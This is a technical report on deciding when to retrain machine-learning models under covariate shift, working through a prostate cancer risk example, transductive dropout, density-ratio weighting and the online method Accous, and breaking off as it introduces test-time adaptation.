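# When to retrain a model adapted to covariate shift as new unlabelled data arrives

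## Covariate shift and what there is to update

A predictive model is trained on past cases with known outcomes, then used on new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs between the two groups, but the probability of each outcome given the features is the same. Statisticians can adapt a model to this shift using only the features of the new cases. The mix of new cases keeps changing after deployment, so the model's owner has to decide when, if ever, to retrain it.

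This report's running example is prostate cancer, taken from *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Chan, Alaa and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers a country whose privacy rules prevent access to patients' outcomes. It uses data on 240,486 patients from SEER, an American cancer registry programme, and 10,086 from Prostate Cancer UK. Chan and colleagues trained on the American outcomes and used the British ones only for evaluation. Both datasets recorded age, clinical stage, treatment, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker of the disease) and the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade for how aggressive the tumour looks. The American patients had an average age of 66 and an average PSA of 14.8, while the British patients averaged 70 and 18.4. The British patients also had higher Gleason scores but less advanced clinical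 stages. The American records are the source data and the British inputs are the target data. A model that trains on both is called shift-aware.

### What unlabelled inputs can show

Covariate shift means that the distribution of patients' features, p(x), differs between source and target, while p(y|x), the probability of each outcome y given those features, stays the same. In the running case, this assumes that a 70-year-old man with a PSA of 18 and a Gleason score of 7 has the same risk on both sides of the Atlantic, which is a substantial claim about two health systems. Clinical researchers also call covariate shift case-mix shift. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model built on adults and then used on children.

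Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), and prostate cancer also has an example of this. Pathologists used to add the two most common grades in a biopsy to get the Gleason score. Under guidelines from 2005, they add the most common grade and the highest one, which moved many tumours up a class though the tumours had not changed. Thomsen, Garmo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal changes in cause‐specific death in men with localised prostate cancer*, followed 19,330 Swedish men who were diagnosed between 2000 and 2010 and had surgery. After adjustment for Gleason score, PSA, stage and age, among other things, men diagnosed in 2009–10 died of prostate cancer at 0.58 times the rate of men diagnosed in 2000–02, so the same recorded values corresponded to a lower risk. Regrading was probably not the whole cause, since doctors were also taking more biopsy samples and testing more men without symptoms,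 and the study could not separate these effects.

If a model fitted to the 2000–02 patients were still running in 2010 with no outcomes coming in, its owner would have seen the share of men with a Gleason score of 7 rise from 19% to 43%. Deaths from prostate cancer within nine years did not rise: 1.7% of the early group died, against 1.4% of the late group. But the patients seem to be getting sicker on that feature alone, so a method that treated the change as covariate shift would adapt to a sicker population.

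Unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal a change in how inputs map to labels. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of classifying photographs of cats and dogs. If every label flipped and the photographs stayed the same, nothing in the photographs would reveal the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. Without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on the target can be identified only if the labelled source distribution, the target input distribution and the assumptions about the shift together determine a single p(y|x) for the target. The theorem already assumes that both distributions are known exactly, so collecting more unlabelled inputs does not remove this limit.

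A visible change in the inputs does not show whether the risk attached to each input has changed. Suppose that test results for patients who will die and patients who will survive each follow a bell curve, and that new results have moved towards the high end. Under covariate shift, each result carries the same risk of death as before. Under label shift, more patients will die but the distribution of results within each group is unchanged, so each result carries a higher risk than before. The inputs are identical in the two cases, but Garg and colleagues show that the error of any classifier differs between them.

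Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran the check on 1.37 million loans. Four label-free monitors tracked the features, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and repayment, all four moved by exactly zero in every time window. They had to, because each monitor is a function of x, either directly or by way of the model's output. Any method that updates on unlabelled inputs therefore needs an assumption about p(y|x) from outside the data, and covariate shift is the usual one. (Much of the literature says "virtual drift" for a change in p(x) and "real drift" for a change in p(y|x), as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) does.)

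### The density ratio

Granted the assumption, there is a way to estimate how well a model does on the target without a single target label. Define the density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

which is how much more common an input is in the target data than in the source data. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. Weight each source loss by w(x) and take the average:

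E_source[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∫∫ [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p_source(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p_target(x) dy dx = E_target[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The source density cancels, and this step is valid only because p(y|x) is the same function in the source and target distributions, which is the covariate shift assumption. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) gives the full derivation.

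Suppose 10% of American patients and 20% of British patients are over 80, and the model errs on 30% of the over-80s and 10% of everyone else. Its American error rate is 12%. The weights are 2 for the over-80s and 8/9 for the rest, so the weighted American error rate is 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 8/9 × 0.1 = 14%, the same as the British rate. Importance weighting means training on the weighted losses, not just using them to evaluate the model.

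In practice w(x) is unknown, but it can be estimated without outcomes. One way is to pool the source and target inputs, tag each with its origin, and train a classifier to predict the tag. The classifier's odds for "target", multiplied by the ratio of source to target sample size, estimate w(x). New unlabelled inputs affect a weighted model by changing this estimate, which changes the fit.

The weights become unreliable where source data are sparse. If some kind of patient occurs in the target but never in the source, the ratio is infinite and no weighting can help. If such patients are rare in the source but not absent, a few source cases with huge weights can dominate the fit. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends capping the weights, and one version of the method of Elayan and colleagues caps them at 1. Sugiyama and colleagues discuss the softer remedy of raising each weight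 to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In their simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curved function, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs on 2. Choosing the power by weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. Results were similar when they estimated the densities using 100 unlabelled target inputs, but the problem had only one feature. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that no efficient method solves the general problem without extra conditions on the function or the densities.

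Whether weighting is needed depends on the model. A straight line can fit only part of a curve well, and the weights determine which part. A model flexible enough to capture p(y|x) everywhere, with enough data to do so, has the same best fit however the inputs shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, concede this for very large models with unlimited training data, but reply that with finite data a model must be constrained to generalise, which makes it slightly wrong. Elayan and colleagues similarly argue that a finite sample should be used to make the model accurate where the future patients will be. For deep networks, Fang, Lu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, found that the standard two-step method of estimating the weights and then training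 with them does not work well on complex data. So a large covariate shift may well leave the best available predictions almost unchanged, and the main problem may be how confident the model is in them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction for one patient can be uncertain because two men with identical records may fare differently. This is data (aleatoric) uncertainty, the noise left in the label once x is fixed. The prediction can also be uncertain because the source data include hardly any patients like this one, so many parameter settings fit those data about equally well but disagree about him. This is model (epistemic) uncertainty, and data from more patients like him reduce it. They don't reduce data uncertainty, which falls only if doctors measure something more about each patient, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out.

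Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is fixed, and so is the noise at any given x, but more patients fall where source data are scarce. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports this pattern in image models, where model uncertainty rose considerably on test sets unrelated to the training set while data uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

The separation is less clean than that result suggests. Noise can depend on the input, as *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) explains, so average noise rises if a noisier kind of patient becomes more common, even though the noise for any particular record stays the same. Estimates of data and model uncertainty can also be correlated. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, swapping up to half the cat and dog labels in a standard image dataset raised estimated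 data uncertainty and barely changed estimated model uncertainty, yet the two estimates stayed correlated at every noise level. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms are too few for all the notions researchers use them to describe. The rough distinction is still useful for deciding about retraining.

A new unlabelled input cannot reduce model uncertainty, because it carries no information about the outcomes near it. Chan and colleagues argue that an exact Bayesian model, which weighs every parameter setting by its fit to the data, would have the right uncertainty on the target even without target inputs. Practical networks only approximate such a model and are overconfident far from the source data, so Chan and colleagues use the unlabelled inputs to correct this.

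### Three things to update

Full retraining means refitting the whole model, with the new inputs added to the target data and the source cases reweighted, and then redeploying it. It takes the most resources. The owner needs computing power, the source data (all 240,486 American records, in the running case), and someone to choose settings and validate the result, which is difficult without target outcomes. PREDICT Breast, an online tool for breast cancer prognosis, shows how much work this can take, although its developers did have outcomes. The old version was fitted to women diagnosed in 1999–2003 and over-predicted breast cancer deaths by up to 58% in one group of later patients. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, refitted it on 35,474 cases and checked it on about 133,000 more, and the predicted deaths came within 10% of those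 observed. Of the 372,110 registry cases they started from, fewer than half had complete data. Survival had improved for women with the same recorded disease, so this was concept shift, and unlabelled records would not have been enough to correct the model.

An incremental update starts from the model in service and changes some parameters slightly after each input or batch. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends a few such steps rather than training from scratch when a task changes slowly, but it assumes the new data is labelled. Without labels, the updates need a substitute, such as the model's own predictions, which much of test-time adaptation uses. Each update takes little compute, but the model in service is never quite the one anybody validated, and the effects of a bad update carry over into the next.

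Recalibration changes only the intervals or confidence scores around the predictions, so it can't correct a bad prediction. It takes the least work of the three updates, and the owner can do it without new labels by reweighting held-out source cases with w(x). Conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, can be reweighted in this way. Its guarantee then holds under covariate shift when the ratio is known and holds approximately when the ratio is estimated, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026). Survival analysts use "recalibration" differently. The procedure in *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* re-estimates the baseline death rate from recent patients and keeps the effect of each predictor fixed. This changes the predicted risks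 and requires recent outcomes, so it is closer to a small labelled update.

There are five positions on when to do any of this. Chan and colleagues hold that retraining helps only after a significant amount of new data arrives that is further from the source than the original target data. Zhang and colleagues would adapt at every input, because any fixed fit soon becomes stale when the data keep shifting. A third group would keep the predictions and update only their uncertainty estimates. A fourth would monitor for harmful shift, meaning shift that raises the deployed model's error, and retrain only after an alarm. A fifth treats retraining as a budgeting problem and would either follow a fixed schedule or compare the cost of keeping a stale model with the cost of training a new one.

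## The case for retraining rarely

The argument that a shift-aware model seldom needs retraining comes from two sentences in the prostate cancer paper. Chan and colleagues' method, transductive dropout, needs the target inputs during training, and they recognised that this looked unsuitable for a setting where new patients keep arriving. They replied that nobody needs to retrain for every new prediction. Given an initial collection of target inputs, they argued, retraining would be useful only after a significant amount of new data arrived that was "covariate shifted further even than the original targets". Whether they are right depends on what the method learns from unlabelled inputs.

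### How transductive dropout works

Dropout switches off each unit of a neural network at random, with a probability called the dropout rate. Engineers usually use it only during training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on afterwards and run the same patient's data through the network many times, with different units off each time. The average of the runs is the prediction, and their variance is an estimate of model uncertainty. For example, the estimated uncertainty is low if five runs put a man's risk of death between 11% and 13%, and high if they range from 5% to 40%.

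With the same dropout rate for every input, the variance of the predictions often stays small far from the source data. Chan and colleagues show this on a toy problem with one feature, 50 labelled points centred on 7 and 50 unlabelled points centred on 11. The intervals from ordinary Monte Carlo dropout stayed too narrow as the inputs moved away from the labelled points.

Transductive dropout adds a second network that takes a patient's features and outputs a dropout rate for that patient. In the toy problem, the learned rates clustered around 0.18 for source points and spread widely for target points. Dropout switches each unit either on or off, which leaves the training algorithm no gradient to follow when it trains the second network. *Interpretable Policy Learning* (Chan, 2020), a master's dissertation that covers the same method, replaces the switch with a smooth approximation.

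The unlabelled inputs come in through a penalty. Every patient carries a tag, 0 for source and 1 for target. Let V(x) be the variance of the runs for a patient with features x, and convert it to a number between 0 and 1:

ẑ(x) = V(x) / (1 + V(x)).

Training treats ẑ(x) as the estimated probability that the patient belongs to the target data, and penalises bad estimates. The reasoning is that a patient's presence in the target data is a sign that the source data represent him poorly, so the predictions for him should vary more. The whole objective is to minimise

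Σ_source (y_i − ȳ(x_i))² + λ [ −Σ_source log(1 − ẑ(x_i)) − Σ_target log ẑ(x_j) ],

where ȳ(x) is the average of the runs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The published equations leave out the label y_i and the minus signs, but the surrounding text describes this version.) The first sum keeps the predictions accurate on the American patients. The bracket pushes the variance down on American patients and up on British ones.

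A little calculus shows where that push and pull balance. Each source patient adds log(1 + V) to the penalty and each target patient adds log(1 + 1/V). With n source patients and m target patients, the numbers near a given x are proportional to n·p_source(x) and m·p_target(x), and the penalty there is smallest when

V(x) = (m/n) · p_target(x) / p_source(x) = (m/n) w(x).

So the penalty pulls the variance towards the density ratio, scaled by the relative size of the two samples (0.042 in the prostate study). Trained variances will not match this exactly, because the network must also fit the outcomes. In the study, the standard deviation averaged 0.110 on the patients the model got wrong, a variance of roughly 0.012. But the formula still gives the direction new inputs would move the variance after a refit.

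### The prostate cancer study

Chan and colleagues compared transductive dropout with other methods on the British patients. To choose settings without using British outcomes, they held out a tenth of the American patients, picked to resemble the British patients.

They mainly measured how well a model's variance distinguished its wrong predictions from its right ones. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher variance than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also used the AUROC to measure how well each model predicted deaths.

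| Model | AUROC, deaths | AUROC, own errors | Average width of 95% interval | Extra patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, one fixed rate | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.093 | 8 |
| Concrete dropout, one learned rate | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.151 | 76 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.037 | 8 |
| Transductive dropout without the penalty | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.197 | 18 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.130 | 189 |

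The last column assumes that doctors treat men whose predicted risk of death is above 15%. It counts men whom the model wrongly placed below that threshold but whose interval crossed it, assuming that a specialist would then review them and classify them correctly. Transductive dropout scored 0.857 for detecting its own errors, 0.063 higher than concrete dropout, the best other published method.

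The model in the row without the penalty has the second network but uses the British inputs only to choose validation patients, and it already reached 0.808. Of the total gain of 0.127 over ordinary dropout, 0.078 therefore came from letting the dropout rate vary between patients and 0.049 from the unlabelled inputs. Only the 0.049 could become outdated when the British population changes. However, adding the penalty raised the treatment count from 18 to 189. If that is the benefit the clinic cares about, nearly all of it depends on the British inputs.

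These measures have two gaps. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the variances, so doubling every variance would leave it unchanged. A model could therefore score well while being far too confident or cautious overall. The treatment count does depend on the size of the intervals, but it includes only men who benefited from a review. The study does not report how many men a specialist would have reviewed without any benefit to them.

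Chan and colleagues found that the men the model got wrong had an average age of 74 and an average PSA of 28.6, compared with 70 and 18.4 for all the British patients. They were also twice as likely to have had surgery as the men it got right. This fits the idea that errors are more common where American data are sparse. The pattern may also arise because sicker men have less predictable outcomes, which reweighting or retraining would not fix.

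### What later researchers did with the idea

The most direct criticism of transductive dropout is that it requires the source and target data at the same time, as Zhou and Levine (2021) point out in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*. An owner who has to give up the American records after the first training run therefore cannot retrain the model. Zhou and Levine's method keeps a compact summary of what the network learned from the labelled data, as a Gaussian distribution over its parameters. At deployment it adjusts each of ten networks to make their predictions on the unlabelled inputs more confident, while the summary keeps the parameters near their trained values. On corrupted photographs it reached 63% accuracy, compared with 46% for an unadapted ensemble.

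That method uses target inputs in the opposite way from transductive dropout. It makes each network more confident about them, and measures uncertainty only by the disagreement between the ten networks. It also assumes that every input has one clear label, even if that label is unknown. This is plausible for a photograph of a car or a bicycle, but much less so for whether a man with a given PSA and Gleason score will die of his cancer, so the method is not an obvious replacement in the running example.

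Other researchers also used unlabelled inputs to show a network where to be unsure, but supplied the inputs themselves. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) did this before transductive dropout, in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, by adding random noise to the training inputs and training the network to give wide predictions there. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) uses generated inputs. In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), the designer chooses a set of context inputs, and the prior assigns high uncertainty to those inputs and, if the function is smooth, to others nearby. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) tests four ways of training Bayesian networks on inputs from outside the source distribution, which it describes as uncommon within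 Bayesian inference itself. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the unlabelled target data to calibrate prediction sets instead of to train the model, with the model's own predictions in place of labels. Coverage under shift improved, and the sets got larger.

The most closely related method is in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020). It makes several copies of a trained classifier. For each copy, it picks one class, gives that label to every unlabelled input, and trains the copy a little further on the source data plus these made-up labels. Training stops early, when accuracy on held-out source data begins to fall. By then each copy has learned its made-up label for the unfamiliar inputs but still classifies the familiar ones correctly, so the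 copies disagree mainly on unfamiliar inputs. As in transductive dropout, the unlabelled data create a spread in the predictions that shows which inputs have less trustworthy predictions.

### The argument for waiting

Chan and colleagues offer no experiment for their claim about retraining. The toy problem has one fixed set of target points, and the prostate study has a single batch of British patients. The appendix adds three small public datasets, on breast cancer, iris flowers and wine. For each, they sampled a test set weighted towards one end of the data's main axis of variation. Transductive dropout ranked its own errors better than the other methods ranked theirs on all three datasets, but the margins on the iris and wine data were within the error bars. In the appendix, no new data arrives over time and the test distributions don't change. Chan's dissertation reprints the method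 and the prostate study but omits the passage on retraining.

So the claim has to rest on the method's design, which makes a good case for it. The second network sets a dropout rate from the patient's features, so when a new man arrives, the main network can make its runs at his rate and the variance can be calculated from them without refitting either network. Țifrea and colleagues have some evidence that this kind of learning carries over to new inputs. Their ensembles detected unfamiliar images equally well among the unlabelled images they had trained on and among fresh ones from the same distribution, with an average AUROC of 0.95 in both cases.

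Adding a few new patients also changes little. A hundred more British men would make up about 1% of the target sum in the penalty and 0.04% of all the records. Without labels, they would add no information about who dies. Refitting would probably also require a new search for settings, because the validation patients have to resemble the new target population.

Chan and colleagues' stated aim also supports retraining rarely, though they do not make this argument. They want the variance, among target patients, to be higher for those who are rarer in the source data. That ordering depends only on the American records, which never change. A network that achieved it for every possible patient would therefore never need refitting, however the British population changed.

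The penalty does not quite train for that aim, though, because it pulls the variance towards the density ratio, which depends on both populations. Suppose the British mix stays the same while the number of British records doubles. Then m/n doubles, and so does the variance that minimises the penalty for every patient. The model becomes less certain although neither the mix nor any outcome has changed, and the AUROC for errors would not reveal it. An owner who retrains should therefore keep the balance between the two sums fixed. Otherwise, retraining on schedule could be worse than leaving the model alone.

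The 1% figure is also an average, and it can mislead when the new patients are alike, because the effect of new data depends on how much data there already was in that region. Suppose the original data had 240 American men and 10 British men in one group. The variance that minimises the penalty is 10/240, or about 0.04. If all hundred new patients belong to this group, the ratio becomes 110/240, or 0.46. A prediction between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the refit would raise the variance to that limit. If the hundred new patients were instead men over 80, and the data already had 2,000 British men over 80, the variance for that group would rise by only 5%.

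For some related methods, the time retraining takes is a weaker reason to wait. Țifrea and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hospital fine-tunes its detector at the end of each week on that week's unlabelled X-rays, to catch outbreaks of new diseases. The fine-tuning took about five minutes on two graphics processors. They do not recommend the method for real-time use, so the example supports retraining in regular batches, not at every input. The scenario is also easier than the prostate one, because doctors examine the flagged X-rays and their labels go into training the next week's model.

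### Three ways the patients could change

An old model may cope rather well in the simplest case, where the British patients keep moving in the direction they had already moved, towards older men with higher PSA. Chan and colleagues would retrain in this case. The nearest available evidence for keeping the old model comes from Țifrea and colleagues, who tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on source images and a set of known outliers. The outliers were photographs degraded in various ways and at graded levels of severity. After training on mildly degraded photographs, the classifier separated severely degraded ones from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. For the worst kind of degradation, the scores fell to 0.78 and 0.67.

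These results are for images, and the task was to detect shifted inputs, which differs from predicting errors about patients. Severe degradation is also easier to detect in general. An ordinary ensemble trained without outliers scored 0.84 on severely degraded CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.68 on mildly degraded ones. Still, a model that has learned to assign high uncertainty to men of 80 with a high PSA seems likely to assign at least as much to men of 90 with a higher one.

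Transductive dropout has a particular weakness here because it uses the dropout rate to create variance. If the network drops a weight of size m with probability r, the weight's variance is m²r(1 − r). This is greatest at a rate of one half and falls to zero at a rate of 1, when every weight is dropped and every run gives the same answer. Training does not determine the rate beyond the range of the original patients. If the rate keeps rising with age and PSA, the oldest and sickest men could get a spuriously confident prediction. The owner can check for this without retraining by looking at the rates that the second network gives to new patients.

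A system that causes its own shift could meet the condition for retraining many times. Chan's dissertation proposes transductive dropout for programs that learn to copy an expert's decisions. Each small mistake takes such a program further from the situations in the expert's records, so its inputs may keep drifting away from them for as long as it runs.

New data that shifts the population in a new direction is more dangerous. If a British screening programme starts to refer many men under 50, who are scarce in both the American and the original British data, the average age of its patients might fall from 70 towards the American average of 66. By that measure the population is moving back towards the source, so an owner following the rule would see no reason to retrain. But the second network learned from a target population older than the source, and it may well give low dropout rates to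 young men. The model would then be confident about the patients for whom it has the fewest outcomes. The word "further" in the rule assumes that distance from the source can be measured along one line.

The image experiments support this worry. On severe degradation in CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure scored 0.98 when the known outliers were mildly degraded photographs, but 0.86 when they were unrelated photographs from a general collection. In CIFAR-100, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Only the direction of the training outliers differed. Țifrea and colleagues conclude that methods of this type deteriorate drastically when the training outliers do not resemble those encountered in use.

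Their own ensembles were more robust in a milder test. The ensembles trained on clean photographs of unfamiliar classes and were then tested on degraded photographs of the same classes. On CIFAR-10 the average AUROC was 0.93 with no degradation, 0.93 with mild degradation and 0.91 with severe. But the ensembles had already trained on those classes, so only the degradation was new, whereas men under 50 would be entirely new.

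For a stream like this, a small batch may justify a refit because the new men fill a region that was nearly empty. The owner could instead have prepared for such data in the first training run. Hafner and colleagues train on noisy inputs that surround the source data in every direction, so their network's uncertainty does not depend on the direction in which the first target population lay. How far this protection extends from the source data depends on how much noise they add.

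The last possibility is that the stream moves back towards the source, in which case the old model's predictions may be needlessly uncertain. In the earlier invented example, 10% of American and 20% of British patients are over 80. The density ratio for the over-80s is 2, so the penalty pulls their variance towards 0.084, against 0.037 for everyone else. If the British share falls to 10%, the ratio becomes 1, and a refit would pull both groups towards 0.042. Without one, men over 80 keep about twice the variance a refit would give them, and some of them see a specialist unnecessarily.

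Following the rule would mean leaving the model as it is. That is defensible in medicine, where an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a confident mistake, but the unnecessary reviews would continue for as long as the stream stays close to the source. It is also doubtful that the refit would give the right answer. The American data in this example include about 24,000 men over 80 with known outcomes, and they did not change when the British mix did. The model can learn as much about such men as before, yet the refit would halve its variance for them. Țifrea and colleagues make the related point that a classifier may still label shifted images correctly. Being common in the target data is an imperfect sign that a patient is hard to predict.

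## The case for updating at every input

The advice to wait suits inputs whose distribution shifts, stays stable for a while and then shifts again. Zhang and colleagues consider inputs whose distribution keeps shifting, such as those to a program that recognises people by their voices. Voices vary with the recording session, the surroundings and the speaker's health and mood. A model fitted at any one time is then slightly out of date at every later time.

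Waiting to refit leaves a model out of date. Suppose the share of British patients over 80 rises steadily from 20% to 30% over the next 1,000 patients. If the owner refits after every 500 patients, the model is on average 250 patients behind, so the share it reflects is 2.5 percentage points too low. Refitting after every patient removes nearly all of that lag, but the owner still has to estimate the current mix, and one new patient adds very little information about it.

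A rule for waiting also needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how fast the population is changing, which the owner does not know beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' method, Accous, determines from the unlabelled inputs how much history to use, so the owner does not have to guess the speed.

### How Accous works

Accous starts with a labelled source dataset. Unlabelled inputs then arrive in rounds, perhaps only one per round. The input distribution p_t(x) may differ in every round t, while p(y|x) stays the same. In each round, Accous estimates the current density ratio, w_t(x) = p_t(x) / p_source(x), and uses it to refit the predictor.

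The estimate has the form ŵ(x) = exp(−θ·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of features and θ holds the parameters to learn. The loss for one round is half the sum of two averages:

(average over source inputs of log(1 + ŵ(x))) + (average over the round's inputs of log(1 + 1/ŵ(x))).

This is the loss of a classifier that tries to tell source inputs from new ones. It is also the penalty from transductive dropout, with the ratio estimate in place of the variance V(x). Both methods therefore extract the same quantity from unlabelled inputs, which Chan and colleagues use to measure the model's uncertainty and Zhang and colleagues use to weight the labelled cases. Doubling the number of target records would double the estimate in transductive dropout but not in Accous, which averages over each group.

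With only a few inputs per round, a ratio estimated from the latest round is very noisy, while one estimated from the whole history is steadier but may describe a population that no longer exists. Accous runs several estimators at once, on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, so that it doesn't have to choose between the two. At round 100, seven estimators are running: three started at that round, three at round 96 and one at round 64. At round 10,000, only fourteen are running. Each estimator adjusts its θ after every round with an online Newton step, which is a gradient step that gets smaller in directions where large gradients have already accumulated.

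A second algorithm then averages the estimators' parameters, giving more weight to estimators that have recently done well at separating the stream's inputs from the source inputs. This weighting requires no labels. In one test the stream switched back and forth between two populations, and the estimator whose block length matched the time between switches received the most weight. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) combines models in a similar way for deep networks, but weights them by their estimated accuracy, which requires labels after every round.

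Finally, Accous refits the predictor on all the labelled source cases, each weighted by ŵ_t(x). In the running example, a new British patient would only change how much each American patient counts, and would not become a training case.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues measure the gap between the expected loss of the predictor in use and that of the best predictor of the same type for that round's population, averaged over all T rounds. The standard of comparison therefore moves with the population. They prove that, with high probability, the average gap is at most

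n^(−1/2) + max{(V/T)^(1/3), T^(−1/2)},

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of source cases and V is the total movement of the input distribution, which is the sum over rounds of ∫ |p_t(x) − p_{t−1}(x)| dx.

The n^(−1/2) part comes from having a finite number of labelled cases, and unlabelled data cannot reduce it. The rest depends on V/T, the average movement per round. If the population moves an eighth as fast, (V/T)^(1/3) halves. If it hardly moves, this part shrinks as T^(−1/2), the same rate as adapting once to a fixed population. Zhang and colleagues give evidence that the rate could hardly be improved even if the true label arrived after each prediction. So under covariate shift, a well-designed method may learn at nearly the same rate without new labels as with them.

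The proof shows that the predictor's average gap is at most a constant times the average error in the estimated density ratio ŵ_t, plus a term due to the finite source data. Accuracy on the stream therefore depends on how well the estimators track the ratio, so most of the method is about estimating it.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the density ratio has a finite upper limit. A stream that includes men under 50 would break the guarantee if the source data has none. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly, and develops an estimator for unbounded ratios.

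The true ratio must also have the form exp(−θ·φ(x)) in every round. If φ contained only age and PSA, the estimated ratio could rise or fall with age but could not peak at 70, so it could not capture a shift towards men of about 70 and away from both younger and older men. Zhang and colleagues suggest neural networks and other richer models as future work.

Adaptation is worthwhile only if the predictor is also too simple to capture p(y|x) exactly. Otherwise, a good initial fit would never become stale. The guarantee limits how far Accous falls short of the best available predictor, but it does not compare Accous with a fixed model, which may fall short by just as little.

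### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested this on streams of 10,000 rounds. On the four benchmark datasets, each round had five inputs from a mixture of two populations whose proportions changed over time. They compared Accous with a fixed model and with methods that estimated the ratio from the current round alone or from all past rounds. The table gives average error rates for a slow, steady shift and for abrupt switches between the two populations.

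| Data and shift | Fixed model | Current round only (best of four methods) | All history | Accous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, slow | 39.55% | 37.85% | 37.40% | 35.92% |
| Breast, slow | 10.25% | 6.90% | 3.59% | 4.60% |
| MNIST-SVHN, slow | 8.19% | 6.24% | 6.65% | 5.93% |
| CIFAR10-CINIC10, slow | 29.24% | 29.18% | 28.17% | 27.80% |
| Diabetes, abrupt | 37.85% | 37.00% | 39.17% | 36.45% |
| Breast, abrupt | 9.92% | 6.52% | 4.67% | 3.68% |
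| MNIST-SVHN, abrupt | 11.28% | 10.21% | 13.68% | 9.54% |
| CIFAR10-CINIC10, abrupt | 34.75% | 33.80% | 32.61% | 31.08% |

On MNIST-SVHN, which combines handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers, Accous made 28% fewer errors than the fixed model under the slow shift. Zhang and colleagues also tested shifts that followed a smooth cycle or switched at random, and Accous beat the fixed model in all sixteen combinations of data and shift. On the diabetes data, though, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

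The Breast data show that forgetting old inputs can increase error. When the shift was slow, those inputs were still informative, and using all of them gave the lowest error, 3.59%, against 4.60% for Accous. The order reversed when the shift was abrupt. On MNIST-SVHN, using all history was worse than never updating under both the abrupt shift and the smooth cycle, with errors of 15.38% against 9.98% under the smooth cycle.

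The closest test of updating at every input used simulated data with one input per round. Under the slow shift, the fixed model's error was 32.9%. Three standard weighting methods that used only the newest input did worse, with errors of 36% to 38%, while Accous, which reuses earlier inputs, reached 27.7%. The three methods were also worse than the fixed model under the other three shifts. The case for updating at every input therefore depends on reusing earlier inputs sensibly.

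The last experiment used a real shift. The Yearbook dataset contains 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, and the task is to predict the student's gender. Zhang and colleagues trained on photographs from before 1945 and then processed later ones in order, ten per round. The method that used all history worked well at first, but its error grew large after about 400 rounds. Accous did better than every other method. The shift may not be pure covariate shift, since a hairstyle that indicated a girl in 1940 might not have done so in 1975.

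Two of the four benchmarks favoured the method because their source data already included some of each population. In MNIST-SVHN, 10% of the source images were handwritten, so handwritten digits could be at most about 10 times as common in the stream as in the source. The experiments also measured only classification error, so they do not show whether the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable.

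A more basic limitation is that every method in the comparison except the fixed model updated in every round. The results support adapting to a moving stream, but they do not show that updating every round is better than updating every fifty rounds.

### Adapting without the source data

Accous needs all the source data in every round, so a hospital that receives a trained model without the patient records it was trained on could not run Accous. Test-time adaptation was designed for this situation, and it also takes much less computation.

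The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It adjusts a trained classifier using only the classifier's own predictions on new inputs. If the classifier gives class k the probability p_k, the entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

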